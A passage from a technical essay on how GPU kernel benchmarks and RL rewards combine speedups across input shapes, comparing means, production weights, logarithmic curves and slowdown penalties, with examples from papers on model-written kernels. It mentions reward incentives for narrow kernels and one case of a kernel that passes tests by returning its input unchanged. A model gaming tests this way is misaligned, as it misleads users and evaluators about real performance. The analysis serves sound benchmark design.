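The geometric mean therefore protects well against a kernel that specializes in one shape out of ten, but much less well against one that specializes in two or three. The risk under a given rule also depends on the baseline. Sevenfold or eightfold speedups are possible when the baseline is slow. In the grouped matrix multiplication contest, the sixth-placed entry ran more than seven times as fast as the organizers' slow reference kernel on all four shapes. Such speedups are out of reach against a well-tuned baseline. With margins like Brian's 6 to 14% over PyTorch, even the arithmetic mean gives little reward for neglecting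 the other shapes.

The means differ much less over small gains than over large ones. Nematallah considers a tenfold speedup on one of two benchmarks, with no change on the other. The arithmetic mean treats this as equal to a speedup of 5.5 on both, the geometric mean 3.3 (this should be √10, or about 3.16), and the harmonic mean 1.8. If the speedup on the one benchmark is only twofold, the equivalents are gains of about 50%, 40% and 30% on both.

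Nematallah also compares speeding up the same benchmark again with speeding up a second one. Under the arithmetic mean, after a 5.5-fold speedup on one benchmark, a further 1.8-fold speedup on it is worth as much as a 5.5-fold speedup on the other. Under the harmonic mean, by contrast, after a 1.8-fold speedup on one benchmark, it takes a further 5.5-fold speedup on it to equal a 1.8-fold speedup on the other.

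Nematallah counts both the growing and the shrinking effect as reasons to avoid averaging speedups this way. For kernels, only the growing effect seems to me a good reason, because it corresponds to nothing the user experiences. The shrinking effect describes something real, since a shape that already takes very little time has little left to save.

Nematallah notes that the arithmetic mean of ten equal values can't fall by more than 10%, however small one of them becomes. If the broad kernel became ten times slower on one shape, so that its speedup there fell from 1.5 to 0.15, its arithmetic mean would drop only to 1.37, while its geometric mean would drop to 1.19 and its harmonic mean to 0.79. A model that maximizes the arithmetic mean can therefore neglect a shape entirely for a small, fixed loss in score, while the possible gain on another shape has no upper limit.

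### A reward that is linear in speedup

*Kevin* rewards a correct kernel with 0.3 plus its speedup. Each task has only one shape, so the reward doesn't average over shapes. But training pushes the model toward a higher expected reward over the many kernels it writes. Because the reward is linear in speedup, this expectation acts as an arithmetic mean of speedups, with much the same bias as averaging speedups over shapes. *CUDA-L1* (2025) and *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) describe training set-ups that also use the plain ratio of baseline time to kernel time.

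The bias arises because speedup is a convex function of runtime, so saving some amount of time raises it more than losing the same amount lowers it. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds. One model always writes kernels that take 100. For another model, half the kernels take 50 and half take 150. Both models average 100 microseconds, but the first has an average speedup of 1, while the second averages 2 and 0.67, or 1.33. A reward that decreased linearly with runtime would rate the two models equally.

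The same arithmetic applies to a single kernel that takes 50 microseconds on one shape and 150 on another, and to timing errors. *CUDA-L1* reports that repeated timings of identical code varied considerably. If the errors are symmetric in time, they slightly raise the average measured speedup. Separately, a bad measurement occasionally produces a false speedup.

In practice, the risk of scoring 0 counteracts the incentive to write erratic kernels. In *Kevin*, a wrong kernel scores 0 and a correct one that matches PyTorch's speed scores 1.3. An ambitious rewrite that works half the time therefore needs a speedup above 2.3 to be worth attempting, and one that works a quarter of the time needs a speedup above 4.9. In Baronio and colleagues' simpler set-up, where the model writes each kernel in one attempt, the reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. They thought one reason was that the model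 favored correctness over risky optimizations.

In their main set-up, the model revises a kernel over several turns, and each turn earns its own score plus a discounted sum of the later ones. With their discount factor of 0.4, a broken kernel followed immediately by one with a speedup of 3 earns 0.4 × 3.3 = 1.32 from it, slightly more than a correct kernel at PyTorch's speed earns by itself. The model therefore loses less when a risky change breaks the kernel. They also tried crediting each turn with the best discounted later score instead of the sum, which favors one excellent kernel over several good ones. The sum with a discount factor of 0.4 worked best over eight turns.

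The results also show that average speedup can differ between models that beat PyTorch equally often. On 100 new tasks, taking the best of 16 attempts with eight turns each, the model trained over several turns had an average speedup of 1.10 and the one trained on single attempts had 0.85. Both were correct on 82% of the tasks and faster than PyTorch on 43%, but the first reached a speedup of at least 1.5 on 20% of tasks and the second on 16%. The higher average thus reflects how fast the kernels were. Both models trained on the same score for each kernel, so this comparison can't show whether a different reward would have spread the gains more widely.

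### When erratic attempts do no harm

Sometimes the goal is one excellent kernel, and failed attempts don't matter. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a single problem and keep the best solution it finds. One of their problems is TriMul, an operation from the protein-folding program AlphaFold that GPU MODE used for a contest. The reward is inversely proportional to the geometric mean of the runtimes over a fixed set of shapes, or 0 if the kernel is wrong.

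The method maximizes an "entropic" objective instead of the expected reward. For one starting point, this objective is the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and a larger β gives the best attempts more weight. Dividing by β puts it on the same scale as the reward. Suppose a steady model always gets a reward of 1, and an erratic one gets 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The erratic model has a lower expected reward, 0.9, but with β = 2 it scores 1.47 and the steady model scores 1. As β grows, this score approaches the maximum reward.

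In a comparison of variants on TriMul, the best kernel took 1203 microseconds with the entropic objective and 1986 with the expected reward. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that a model maximizing the expected reward can settle on safe solutions, much as Baronio and colleagues observed. So a reward that is convex in runtime does not reliably produce risk-taking, which also depends on how often the risky kernels fail and how much those failures reduce the reward.

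Erratic performance is less harmful across attempts than across shapes, because a developer can discard bad attempts and lose only computing time, while a user who calls ten shapes can't discard the nine slow ones. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* combines the shapes with a geometric mean before applying the entropic objective to the score. The objective can therefore push the model toward riskier attempts without making a narrow kernel outrank a broad one.

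### Taking a logarithm before or after the mean

Many training set-ups take the logarithm of the speedup. The effect on a narrow kernel depends on whether this happens before or after the scores for the shapes are combined into one. Taking the logarithm afterward keeps the correct kernels in the same order, because a higher score always has a higher logarithm, but it changes how strongly training reinforces each kernel.

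The table shows how GRPO normalizes finished scores of 0.5, 1, 2 and 8 from a group of four correct kernels, with and without the logarithm.

| Finished score | Normalized | Normalized after taking logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.79 | −1.18 |
| 1 | −0.62 | −0.51 |
| 2 | −0.29 | +0.17 |
| 8 | +1.70 | +1.52 |

The best kernel is the same in both columns. But the kernel with a score of 2 goes from slightly discouraged to slightly encouraged, because the outlier no longer raises the average above that kernel's score. Taking logarithms also weakens the preference for erratic models but doesn't remove it. In the example with runtimes of 50 and 150 microseconds, averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a steady speedup of 1.15, while averaging the speedups directly gives 1.33.

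Taking the logarithm of each speedup before averaging gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, which can rank the kernels differently. In the ten-shape example, the narrow kernel still wins on the logarithm of the arithmetic mean, 0.65 to 0.41, but it loses on the average of the ten logarithms, 0.05 to 0.41. A paper that reports "log speedup" over several shapes therefore has to specify which step comes first, or a reader can't tell which kind of kernel the score favors.

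Researchers have tried several curves besides the plain logarithm:

- *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the base-2 logarithm up to a speedup of 16, so that each doubling earns the same amount. The stated purpose is to keep extreme outliers from dominating the reward.
- *AMDKernelVault* (2026) squares the base-2 logarithm and multiplies it by 0.375. Going from a speedup of 2 to 4 then earns three times as much as going from 1 to 2, and the reward stops growing at 4.
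- Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, use a logistic curve, which flattens toward 1. A correct kernel level with the baseline earns 0.55, one with a speedup of 2 earns 0.77, and one with a speedup of 5 earns 0.985. Going from 5 to 12 earns almost nothing more.

Applying the logistic curve to the finished arithmetic mean would keep the narrow kernel ahead, 0.75 to 0.67. Applying it to each of the ten shapes before averaging would put the broad kernel ahead, 0.67 to 0.55, because a twelvefold speedup would be worth little more than a fivefold one and the narrow kernel's low scores on the nine slow shapes would outweigh it.

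A logarithmic score can also rank a correct kernel below a wrong one, because the logarithm is negative for any kernel slower than the baseline. In *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), a search system gives a correct kernel the natural logarithm of its speedup and a kernel with incorrect output −2, so a correct kernel more than 7.4 times slower than the baseline would rank below a wrong one. That may be acceptable, since a kernel that slow has no practical use, but the designer of a reward should choose it knowingly.

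In *DRTriton*, Guo, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with five reward curves, which were the logarithm of the speedup and the speedup raised to four powers from 0.25 to 1. The logarithm gave the highest shares of correct kernels (42.3%) and of kernels faster than PyTorch (18.6%), against 32.0% and 3.1% with the plain speedup. All five curves put the correct kernels for a given program in the same order, so the gap must come from the strength of the updates.

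The logarithm may have helped mainly by separating slow kernels more sharply, although Guo and colleagues did not test this. Their training algorithm weights each correct kernel by e^(r/0.1), where r is the speed reward. If r is the natural logarithm of the speedup, the weight equals the speedup to the tenth power. A kernel with a speedup of 0.4 then gets 1024 times the weight of one with a speedup of 0.2. If r is the plain speedup, it gets only about 7 times the weight. Above a speedup of 1, the plain speedup separates kernels more sharply. But small models write many correct kernels that are slower than PyTorch. Even the finished model, without additional search, got 87% of single-operator programs right but beat PyTorch on only 32%. Each program in the experiment has one set of input sizes, so the experiment is evidence about learning speed and not about narrow kernels.

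### Effort and diminishing returns

A 1% gain is usually easier to achieve on some shapes than on others, although the calculations so far have assumed equal difficulty. These differences can weaken the arithmetic mean's incentive to specialize in one shape.

Suppose a programmer has ten days to optimize a kernel for ten shapes, all starting at a speedup of 1, and each day spent on a shape multiplies its speedup by 1.15. Spending all ten days on one shape raises its speedup to 4.05, while spending one day on each shape raises all ten speedups to 1.15.

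| | Ten days on one shape | One day on each shape |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Geometric mean | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.08 | 1.15 |

If each day of work multiplies a shape's speedup by 1.15, the arithmetic mean favors spending all the days on one shape, the harmonic mean favors spreading them evenly, and the geometric mean is the same either way. If each day instead adds 0.15 to the speedup, ten days on one shape bring its speedup to only 2.5. The arithmetic mean over ten shapes is then 1.15 whether the work goes to one shape or is spread at one day each, but the geometric mean favors spreading, at 1.15 to 1.10. If returns diminish any faster, the arithmetic mean also favors an even spread.

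Returns on a single kernel eventually diminish, because no kernel can run faster than its roofline time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a problem whose best known runtime is 2000 microseconds. Getting to 1900 might take a breakthrough, but a reward based on inverse runtime would rise by only about 5%. For TriMul on an H100 GPU, the best human entry in their comparison took 1371 microseconds and their own kernel took 1161. Later in 2026, *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues) reported 1129 microseconds with a different training method, 2 microseconds faster than the best previously published result. The measurement conditions weren't identical, but the gains have clearly become small.

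Differences in effort can also favor the narrow kernel. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* justifies its logarithm by saying that doubling the speed of a well-optimized kernel is arguably harder than speeding up an unoptimized one fiftyfold. The shapes in a benchmark may differ in the same way if the baseline has good code for some sizes and poor code for others. A fiftyfold speedup on one shape with poor baseline code would give the guarded kernel an arithmetic mean of 5.9, possibly with less work than the broad kernel took. Diminishing returns set in only after the model has made that easy gain, and by then the score may already have reinforced the narrow kernel.

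Training can reinforce a narrow kernel only if the model writes one, and Redko and colleagues found that models without such training mostly reused the same settings at every size. Under the arithmetic mean, specialization is more likely to begin when one kernel in a group happens to suit one shape unusually well and gets a high score for it. Training then makes similar kernels more common in later groups.

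### Specialization that every mean rewards

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) defends specialization with the example of a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for a chain of five operations. Because the number of channels was known in advance, the kernel could process all of them in one unrolled loop without writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory, and it ran 2.2 times faster than PyTorch. The paper argues that testing such a kernel on other shapes would measure its robustness rather than the quality of the optimization. It contrasts this kernel with one that returns its input unchanged because the test values all happen to be positive, which gives wrong answers on other valid inputs of the same shape. The argument is persuasive if the user will run the kernel only on the listed shapes, but if those shapes are a sample from a wider range, the user also needs robustness.

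Jiang and colleagues' TriMul kernel also chooses the code for its main matrix computation based on the input shape. Their system optimized the geometric mean over seven cases, so optimizing this mean evidently allows specialized code.

One entry in AMD's contest on 8-bit matrix multiplication used specialized code for a shape on which its ordinary kernel left more than two thirds of the MI300X chip idle. With M = 1024, N = 1536 and K = 7168, dividing the output into tiles of 128 by 128 gives only 96 tiles for the chip's 304 compute units. The entrant therefore used stream-K, a method that divides the work more finely. Each tile needs 56 steps along the K dimension, and the entrant spread the resulting 5376 steps over the compute units, with no more than 18 on each.

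In the stream-K kernel, several units can work on the same tile and then have to add up their partial results. Adding them directly into the 16-bit output lost too much accuracy to match the reference, so the entrant needed a separate 32-bit buffer. The extra memory traffic cancelled most of the gain on many shapes. The entrant therefore used the stream-K kernel only for the few shapes where it was still faster and kept the ordinary kernel for the rest.

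Under the contest's geometric mean over six shapes, a 20% cut in runtime on one shape would lower the entry's mean runtime by 3.6%. Without the guard, a 4.6% slowdown on each of the other five would have cancelled that gain.

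## How should shapes be weighted by production use?

The stream-K calculation gives the contest's six shapes equal weight. They rarely matter equally in a user's workload, because some calls are far more frequent or take far longer than others. Production weights account for these differences, but setting them requires someone to record a real workload, choose what to count and decide which shapes to keep, and each of these choices can change which kernel wins.

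### Call counts and time shares

Suppose a workload makes 9,000 small calls and 100 large ones, and the baseline takes 10 microseconds per small call and 5,000 per large call. The small calls take 90 milliseconds in total and the large ones take 500. The small calls are 99% of all calls but only 15% of the total time.

Kernel A saves 45 milliseconds by doubling the speed of the small calls, without speeding up the large ones. Kernel B saves 100 milliseconds, although it speeds up the large calls by a factor of only 1.25 and doesn't speed up the small ones.

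| | A: 2x on small calls | B: 1.25x on large calls |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole workload (ms) | 545 | 490 |
| Arithmetic mean, weights from call counts | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean, weights from call counts | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| Harmonic mean, weights from call counts | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean, weights from time shares | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| Geometric mean, weights from time shares | 1.11 | 1.21 |
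| Harmonic mean, weights from time shares | 1.08 | 1.20 |

Weighting by call counts puts A far ahead under all three means, so switching to the harmonic mean doesn't correct the error caused by the wrong weights. Weighting by time shares puts B ahead under all three, and the harmonic mean then equals the exact total-time speedup.

Call counts are the right weights for averaging runtimes. The average runtime per call is 59.9 microseconds for A and 53.8 for B, which ranks them correctly because each average is the total time divided by 9,100 calls. The error comes from weighting speedups by call count. A speedup is a ratio and doesn't include how long the call took, so the weight has to include it.

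Large kernel speedups often have small overall effects because the kernel takes up only a small share of the total running time. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel for the Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the 23% means that the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, it accounted for about 5% of the training time.

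Short calls can still matter if there are enough of them. In *FlashInfer-Bench*, Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) swapped different kernels for one normalization step into a server running the language model Llama-3.1-8B. At batch size 64, the stock kernel takes 11.2 microseconds. When they replaced it with one that takes 24.7, a request took 1055 milliseconds instead of 934, or 13% longer. If the delay had grown in proportion, a third kernel that takes 16.0 microseconds would have added about 43 milliseconds, but it added only 5. Each figure is an average over four requests, so some of this difference may be noise. Still, times measured in isolation don't add up exactly inside a running server, so time shares calculated from them are estimates.

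### When one shape takes half the time

In the ten-shape example, the narrow kernel (12 on one shape, 0.8 on nine) lost badly to the broad one (1.5 on all ten) on total time, but only because its fast shape had just a tenth of the baseline time. If w is that shape's time share and the baseline's total time is 1, the two kernels take:

narrow kernel's time = w/12 + (1 − w)/0.8

broad kernel's time = 1/1.5

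The two are equal at w = 0.5. Once the fast shape takes more than half of the baseline time, the narrow kernel finishes the workload sooner. With ten shapes of 100 microseconds each, this happens when the user calls the fast shape more than nine times as often as each of the others.

| Time share of the fast shape | Broad | Narrow | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
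| 40% | 1.50 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| 80% | 1.50 | 3.16 | 3.75 |

The guarded kernel, which uses the baseline's code for the other nine shapes, overtakes the broad kernel at a share of 36%. The narrow kernel beats the baseline at shares of 21% or more.

A user with a share of 80% should want the specialized kernel, since it finishes the work in less than half the time the broad one needs. The unweighted geometric mean still ranks the broad kernel higher, 1.50 to 1.05. The unweighted arithmetic mean ranks the specialized kernel higher for every user, including the one whose workload it slows down. So an unweighted score can wrongly favor either kernel, and nobody can tell when it does without knowing the shares.

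Making the fast shape faster hardly moves the break-even point, because the narrow kernel spends most of its time on the slow shapes. Even if the fast shape took no time, it would need a 46.7% share for the narrow kernel to match the broad one. At an 80% share, the narrow kernel spends 79% of its runtime on the nine slow shapes, so a 1% gain on those shapes raises the total-time speedup nearly four times as much as a 1% gain on the fast one. Total-time scoring can therefore rank a specialized kernel above a broad one and still reward a model more for speeding up the neglected shapes than for specializing further.

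### Atrex-Bench and its weights

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, introduced Atrex-Bench, a benchmark weighted by production use. They work at Alibaba and drew the tasks from the company's inference clusters, which have more than 10,000 accelerators. The benchmark covers 30 operators (operations such as attention or normalization) and 440 shapes. It draws on 1,303 production profiles from four serving frameworks, covering about 20 deployed models.

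The weights start from the time that all calls of an operator take on the device. Yang and colleagues add this up separately for each application and for two phases: prefill, in which a language model reads the prompt, and decode, in which it writes the answer token by token. Let D(i, a, f) be the time of operator i in application a and phase f, and let D(a, f) be the time of all operators together. If p_a is the application's share of the hours that the fleet's accelerators run, the weight is:

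raw_i = sum over applications a of p_a × (average of D(i, a, f) / D(a, f) over the phases f in which operator i runs)

w_i = raw_i / (raw_1 + raw_2 + … + raw_30)

The formula accounts for calls only by the time they take, so it avoids the error in the example with 9,000 small calls. But averaging over phases can give a larger weight to an operator that uses less total time. Suppose an application spends 10% of its time on prefill and 90% on decode. An operator that takes half of the prefill time and never runs in decode uses 5% of the total time, but contributes 0.5 to the raw weight. A second operator that takes the other half of the prefill time and a tenth of the decode time uses 14% of the total, but contributes only 0.3. The result is therefore not simply a share of GPU time, though counting the phases separately can be defended because prefill determines how long a user waits for the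 first word.

The weights are very uneven:

| Operator | Weight | Shapes | Share if all 440 shapes counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified attention | 36.1% | 25 | 5.7% |
| Fused mixture-of-experts | 10.4% | 23 | 5.2% |
| Block-scaled 8-bit matrix multiplication | 8.5% | 24 | 5.5% |
| 8-bit fused mixture-of-experts | 4.7% | 6 | 1.4% |
| Paged attention for decoding | 4.0% | 8 | 1.8% |
| RMS normalization | 2.5% | 56 | 12.7% |

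The top five operators have about 64% of the weight. RMS normalization has the most shapes, so counting shapes equally would give it more than twice the weight of the main attention operator. Weighting by production time instead gives it about a fourteenth of that operator's weight.

Yang and colleagues tested six coding agents on an accelerator they call XPU-A. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language that hardly appears in the models' training data. The score on a shape is the roofline time divided by the measured time, and an operator's score is the median over the shapes with correct results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but how they compare depends on how the operator scores are combined. The last row of the next table is calculated from the published operator scores, counting missing scores as 0.

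| Combined score over the operators | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with production weights | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| Unweighted median | 0.129 | 0.104 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.134 | 0.147 |

GPT-5.5 leads by 24% on the unweighted median and by 81% on the weighted score, but Opus leads on the unweighted mean. Opus did well on operators limited by memory bandwidth, with a median of 0.207. On compute-bound operators, which include the heaviest ones in production, its median was 0.009, compared with 0.074 for GPT-5.5.

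Two operators account for nearly all of the 0.048 gap between the weighted scores. Unified attention contributes about 0.02, because GPT-5.5 scored 0.07 on it and Opus 0.01. The fused mixture-of-experts operator contributes another 0.023, nearly half of the gap, because of a rule about which code counts. Opus passed the correctness checks there only by falling back on code outside FlyDSL. It has no score for the operator, and the published total fits only if the missing score counts as zero. A user who ran the fallback would still get a correct result at some speed.

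Production weights also don't make an arithmetic mean of roofline fractions reflect total time. For example, two operators might have equal weights and equal roofline times. If one agent reaches 60% of the roofline on the first and 2% on the second, while another reaches 20% on both, the first agent has the higher weighted mean (0.31 versus 0.20), but its kernels take about five times as long in total. A harmonic mean would rank the second agent higher. Yang and colleagues chose the arithmetic mean over the geometric because one failed operator would reduce a geometric mean to zero, and the harmonic mean has the same problem.

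The published formulas weight operators but not the shapes within each operator, which is the more important limitation for a single kernel that runs on many shapes. The median over an operator's shapes is not weighted by call count or runtime. Unified attention has 25 shapes, so a kernel that is correct on all of them gets the score of its 13th-best shape. It could be extremely slow on the 12 shapes ranked below that without lowering its score, even if one of them took most of the attention time in production. The median does not reward a very large speedup on one shape, so the narrow kernel from the ten-shape example would score 0.8 whatever its best speedup, but it does reward specializing in just over half of the shapes.

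One could weight each shape by multiplying its operator's production weight by the fraction of the operator's time that the shape takes. This requires call counts for every shape, which some of the 440 shapes presumably lack, since Yang and colleagues filled in typical batch sizes and token counts where the traces didn't contain them.

### Choosing which recorded shapes to time

*FastKernels* starts from call counts for individual shapes. It ran 11 models on 48 workloads and recorded the tensor sizes, number formats and memory layouts of every call. A model's layers tend to make the same calls, as do decoding steps with the same batch, so it merged identical calls into one entry with a count. This reduced 12.4 million calls to 93,300 entries, and merging across workloads left 87,700 distinct cases.

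Half of the operators have at most seven cases, but operators whose input grows with the number of tokens in each step, such as linear layers and attention during decoding, have thousands. The benchmark times at most five cases per operator (three chosen by number of input elements, then the two most frequent), for a total of 582.

The two places for frequent shapes go to the shapes with the most calls, not those that take the most time. In the example with 9,000 small calls, they would go to the small shape or others like it. The three places chosen by size always include the largest shape, however rarely a model calls it, which prevents the worst consequence of selecting by call count. A medium-sized shape that takes a lot of time can still be left out.

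For some operators, matching the exact shape isn't enough to reproduce production runtimes. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the input values determine which experts get work. *FastKernels* compared real chat requests with random text of the same length on a layer with 128 experts, and only 4 of the 16 busiest experts were the same. The benchmark can therefore replay recorded inputs for such operators. Weighting shapes by production use would be misleading if the kernel ran on unrealistic values.

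*FastKernels* also runs the generated kernels inside whole models on real requests. This removes the need to estimate weights, because each call counts for the time it takes. Four of the five agents reached average speedups between 1.6 and 6.6 over production kernels when the kernels were tested on their own, but no agent's combined speedup across whole models exceeded 1.25. Part of the difference comes from dropping kernels that broke a model. The remaining gains were concentrated in models that spend most of their runtime in the rewritten kernels. Speedups reached 2.2 on the object detector YOLOv10, while language models stayed within 6% of their speed with production kernels.

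The combined score then gives eight families of models equal weight, so that language models don't dominate it. This suits a benchmark meant for many kinds of users. If all eight families run correctly, a 2.2x speedup on YOLOv10 alone raises the geometric mean by 10%. Yang and colleagues instead weighted applications by their hours on the fleet, which suits a company that pays for the machines.

For *FlashInfer-Bench*, Xing and colleagues collected workloads by serving three language models, including DeepSeek-V3, with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They removed workloads that were nearly identical in the dimensions that affect speed, such as batch size, leaving 1,600 workloads for 41 kernel definitions, each of which fixes the model's own dimensions and lets the others vary. Removing near-duplicates keeps a wide range of cases but discards how often each occurred.

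The score then counts all remaining workloads equally. It is KernelBench's fast_p, applied to workloads instead of tasks. Xing and colleagues plot it for different values of p and use the area under the curve as the overall result. A correct workload with a speedup of 3 counts toward the curve from p = 0 to p = 3, so it adds 3 divided by the number of workloads to the area. If p runs from 0 to beyond the largest speedup, the area is the unweighted arithmetic mean of the speedups, with wrong results counted as 0. A benchmark can therefore use real traffic and still have the aggregation rule that most favors narrow kernels.

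### Objections to production weights

Traffic changes, so weights from last year's traces may no longer match the current workload. Yang and colleagues plan to update their weights regularly and freeze each released version so that results stay comparable. Successful optimization also makes weights out of date. If attention takes 36.1% of the time and a new kernel doubles its speed, attention's share falls to 22%. The benchmark would then need new baseline times as well as new call counts for the next round of optimization.

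How much this matters depends on how close the decision was. If the fast shape had a time share of 80% in the trace, the narrow kernel remains the better choice until the share drops below 50%. If the share was 55%, a modest change in traffic would reverse the ranking. It would therefore help to publish the break-even share along with the score.

A harder problem is that workloads differ between users at any one time. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) profiled seven workloads on NVIDIA's A100 to measure the share of runtime spent on operations that generated kernels could plausibly speed up. They excluded the matrix multiplication, attention and convolution routines that experts have already tuned. The share was 8.9% for a 70-billion-parameter language model and 58.2% for a recommender system. On 12 recommender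 problems, the generated kernels won 41.7% of the time, with a median speedup of 1.552. Applying these two figures to both workloads gives an estimated runtime saving of 1.3% for the language model and 8.6% for the recommender. They compared operators, not shapes, but shapes can differ between users in the same way.

An average over users can hide this completely. Suppose two users' workloads take the same total time with the baseline. The narrow kernel's fast shape accounts for 80% of that time for the first user and 20% for the second. The pooled share is then 50%, so the narrow and broad kernels both have a total-time speedup of exactly 1.5, even though the narrow kernel's speedup is 3.16 for the first user and 0.98 for the second.

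Reporting several mixes would show the difference. *FastKernels* does something similar by ranking agents separately for throughput, where the server handles large batches, and for latency, where it handles single requests or small batches. In one of its two set-ups, the agent AKO reached a speedup of 1.08 in throughput and 1.44 in latency. Publishing the baseline and candidate runtimes for every shape would be better still, because users could weight them by their own call counts without running anything. But a training reward has to be one number, so its designer still has to decide how much each mix counts.

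Total-time weights also barely penalize a kernel for being slow on rare shapes. If a shape takes up 0.1% of the baseline's total time and a kernel runs ten times slower on it, the whole workload takes only 0.9% longer. A gain of about 1% on a shape with a 90% share would make up for that. The trade is correct for total time, but a customer whose requests use the rare shape would see a tenfold slowdown.

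One remedy is a minimum weight for each shape. With n shapes, the designer can mix the time shares with equal weights:

new weight = (1 − m) × w_i + m/n

For ten shapes and m = 0.2, every shape gets a weight of at least 2%. The rare shape's weight rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%, so a tenfold slowdown on it makes the weighted total 19% longer. The score is still a total-time speedup, but for a workload that is 80% production traffic and 20% an artificial mix in which all shapes take equal baseline time. However, the fast shape now needs a real time share of 60%, instead of 50%, before the narrow kernel outscores the broad one, so a user with a share of 55% would get the slower kernel. Every value of m involves this trade-off, and the choice depends on how bad a slowdown on a rare shape would be.

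A model can use disclosed weights to decide which shapes to specialize in. In Atrex-Bench, the agents see the shapes but not the roofline times or the timings of the production kernels, and Xing and colleagues keep some workloads hidden on their leaderboard. Hiding the weights helps only partly, because a model can infer them during training from the higher rewards for kernels that are fast on the heavily weighted shapes. Without such training, knowing the shapes may matter less. When Agarwal and colleagues put the exact tensor shapes into the prompt, the tile sizes for matrix multiplication stayed the same in 12 of 19 cases, which is consistent with what Redko and colleagues found.

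If the weights accurately describe a user's workload, specializing in the heavily weighted shapes is useful, and disclosing the weights does that user no harm. Yang and colleagues give an example from production, an attention call with a single sequence of 65,556 tokens and an awkward head dimension of 72. The general production kernel reaches only 36% of the roofline on it. With the help of an optimization agent, two models wrote kernels for this one shape that were 1.11 and 1.17 times as fast. But the experiment didn't test the operator's 20 other shapes in the benchmark.

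A dispatcher can limit the risk of using such a kernel. Xing and colleagues built one that looks up each call's shape in a table of past measurements and runs the fastest kernel recorded for that shape, or the original code if there is none. The lookup takes 1 to 2 microseconds, which added less than 0.8% to the time of a request in their test. It would add 10 to 20% to the 10-microsecond calls in the earlier example, although they report that the overhead becomes negligible when the server records its sequence of GPU operations once and replays it.

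## What do worst-case penalties and capped scores change?

A kernel that ships without a dispatcher runs on every shape, including the ones it is slow on. Some aggregation rules therefore penalize slow shapes more than a plain mean does. Others limit how much one very fast shape can add to the score, partly because very large measured speedups are sometimes false.

The geometric mean can score a kernel that slows down half of the shapes above one that speeds up all of them. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds on each of ten equally weighted shapes. A broad kernel has a speedup of 1.5 on every shape, while a split kernel has a speedup of 4 on five shapes and 0.6 on the other five. The split kernel's geometric mean is √(4 × 0.6), or 1.55, slightly above the broad kernel's 1.5. But the split kernel takes 958 microseconds for one call of each shape, compared with 667 for the broad one,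 and it takes 67% longer than the baseline on half of the shapes.

### Minimum, gate and penalty

The harshest rule scores a kernel by its minimum, the speedup on its worst shape. A no-regression gate rejects any kernel with a speedup below some threshold on any shape, and ranks the rest by an ordinary mean. A slowdown penalty keeps every kernel in the ranking but makes regressions count extra:

penalized score = mean of ln(s_i) − λ × mean of max(0, −ln(s_i))

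The second term is zero for every shape on which the kernel is at least as fast as the baseline, and λ sets how heavily the rule penalizes a slowdown. The table compares the rules on the split kernel and the three kernels from the earlier ten-shape example.

| | Broad: 1.5 on all ten | Split: 4 on five, 0.6 on five | Narrow: 12 on one, 0.8 on nine | Guarded: 12 on one, 1.0 on nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
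| Geometric mean | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.50 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Minimum | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Gate at 0.95, then geometric mean | 1.50 | rejected | rejected | 1.28 |
| Penalized score, λ = 1 | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.25 |

The split kernel has a mean log speedup of 0.44 and a mean log slowdown of 0.26, so its score is 0.18 at λ = 1. The broad kernel moves ahead once λ exceeds 0.13, so even a small penalty changes the order.

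The penalty is equivalent to raising every speedup below 1 to the power 1 + λ before taking the geometric mean. At λ = 1, a speedup of 0.6 counts as 0.36. *GraphNet* (2025), a dataset for testing compilers on whole computational graphs, uses this form in its score. The exponent is p + 1 for correct but slower results, and errors get a fixed factor.

Under the penalty, a 1% gain on a regressed shape counts 1 + λ times as much as a 1% gain elsewhere, until that shape reaches the baseline's speed. This strengthens the incentive to write guards. Adding a guard to the narrow kernel raises its geometric mean by 22%, which the penalty makes equivalent to a 49% gain when λ = 1.

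Neither the gate nor the penalty lowers a kernel's score for shapes it leaves at baseline speed. A guarded kernel with a speedup of 4 on three shapes and 1.0 on seven has no regressions. Its geometric mean of 1.52 still beats the broad kernel's, and only the minimum ranks it lower.

But the minimum is a poor training signal. If a kernel has a speedup of 0.8 on nine shapes, fixing one of them doesn't raise the score until the other eight are fixed too. The shape with the least room for improvement also limits the score. If the baseline already runs at 90% of the hardware's limit on one shape, no kernel can have a minimum speedup above 1.11, however much it improves the others.

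Under the harmonic mean, the split kernel scores far below the broad one even without an added penalty, because slow shapes take up so much of the total time. An explicit penalty is therefore most useful with a geometric mean, or when a slowdown on a rarely used shape would harm a particular customer but hardly affect the total.

### Thresholds in use

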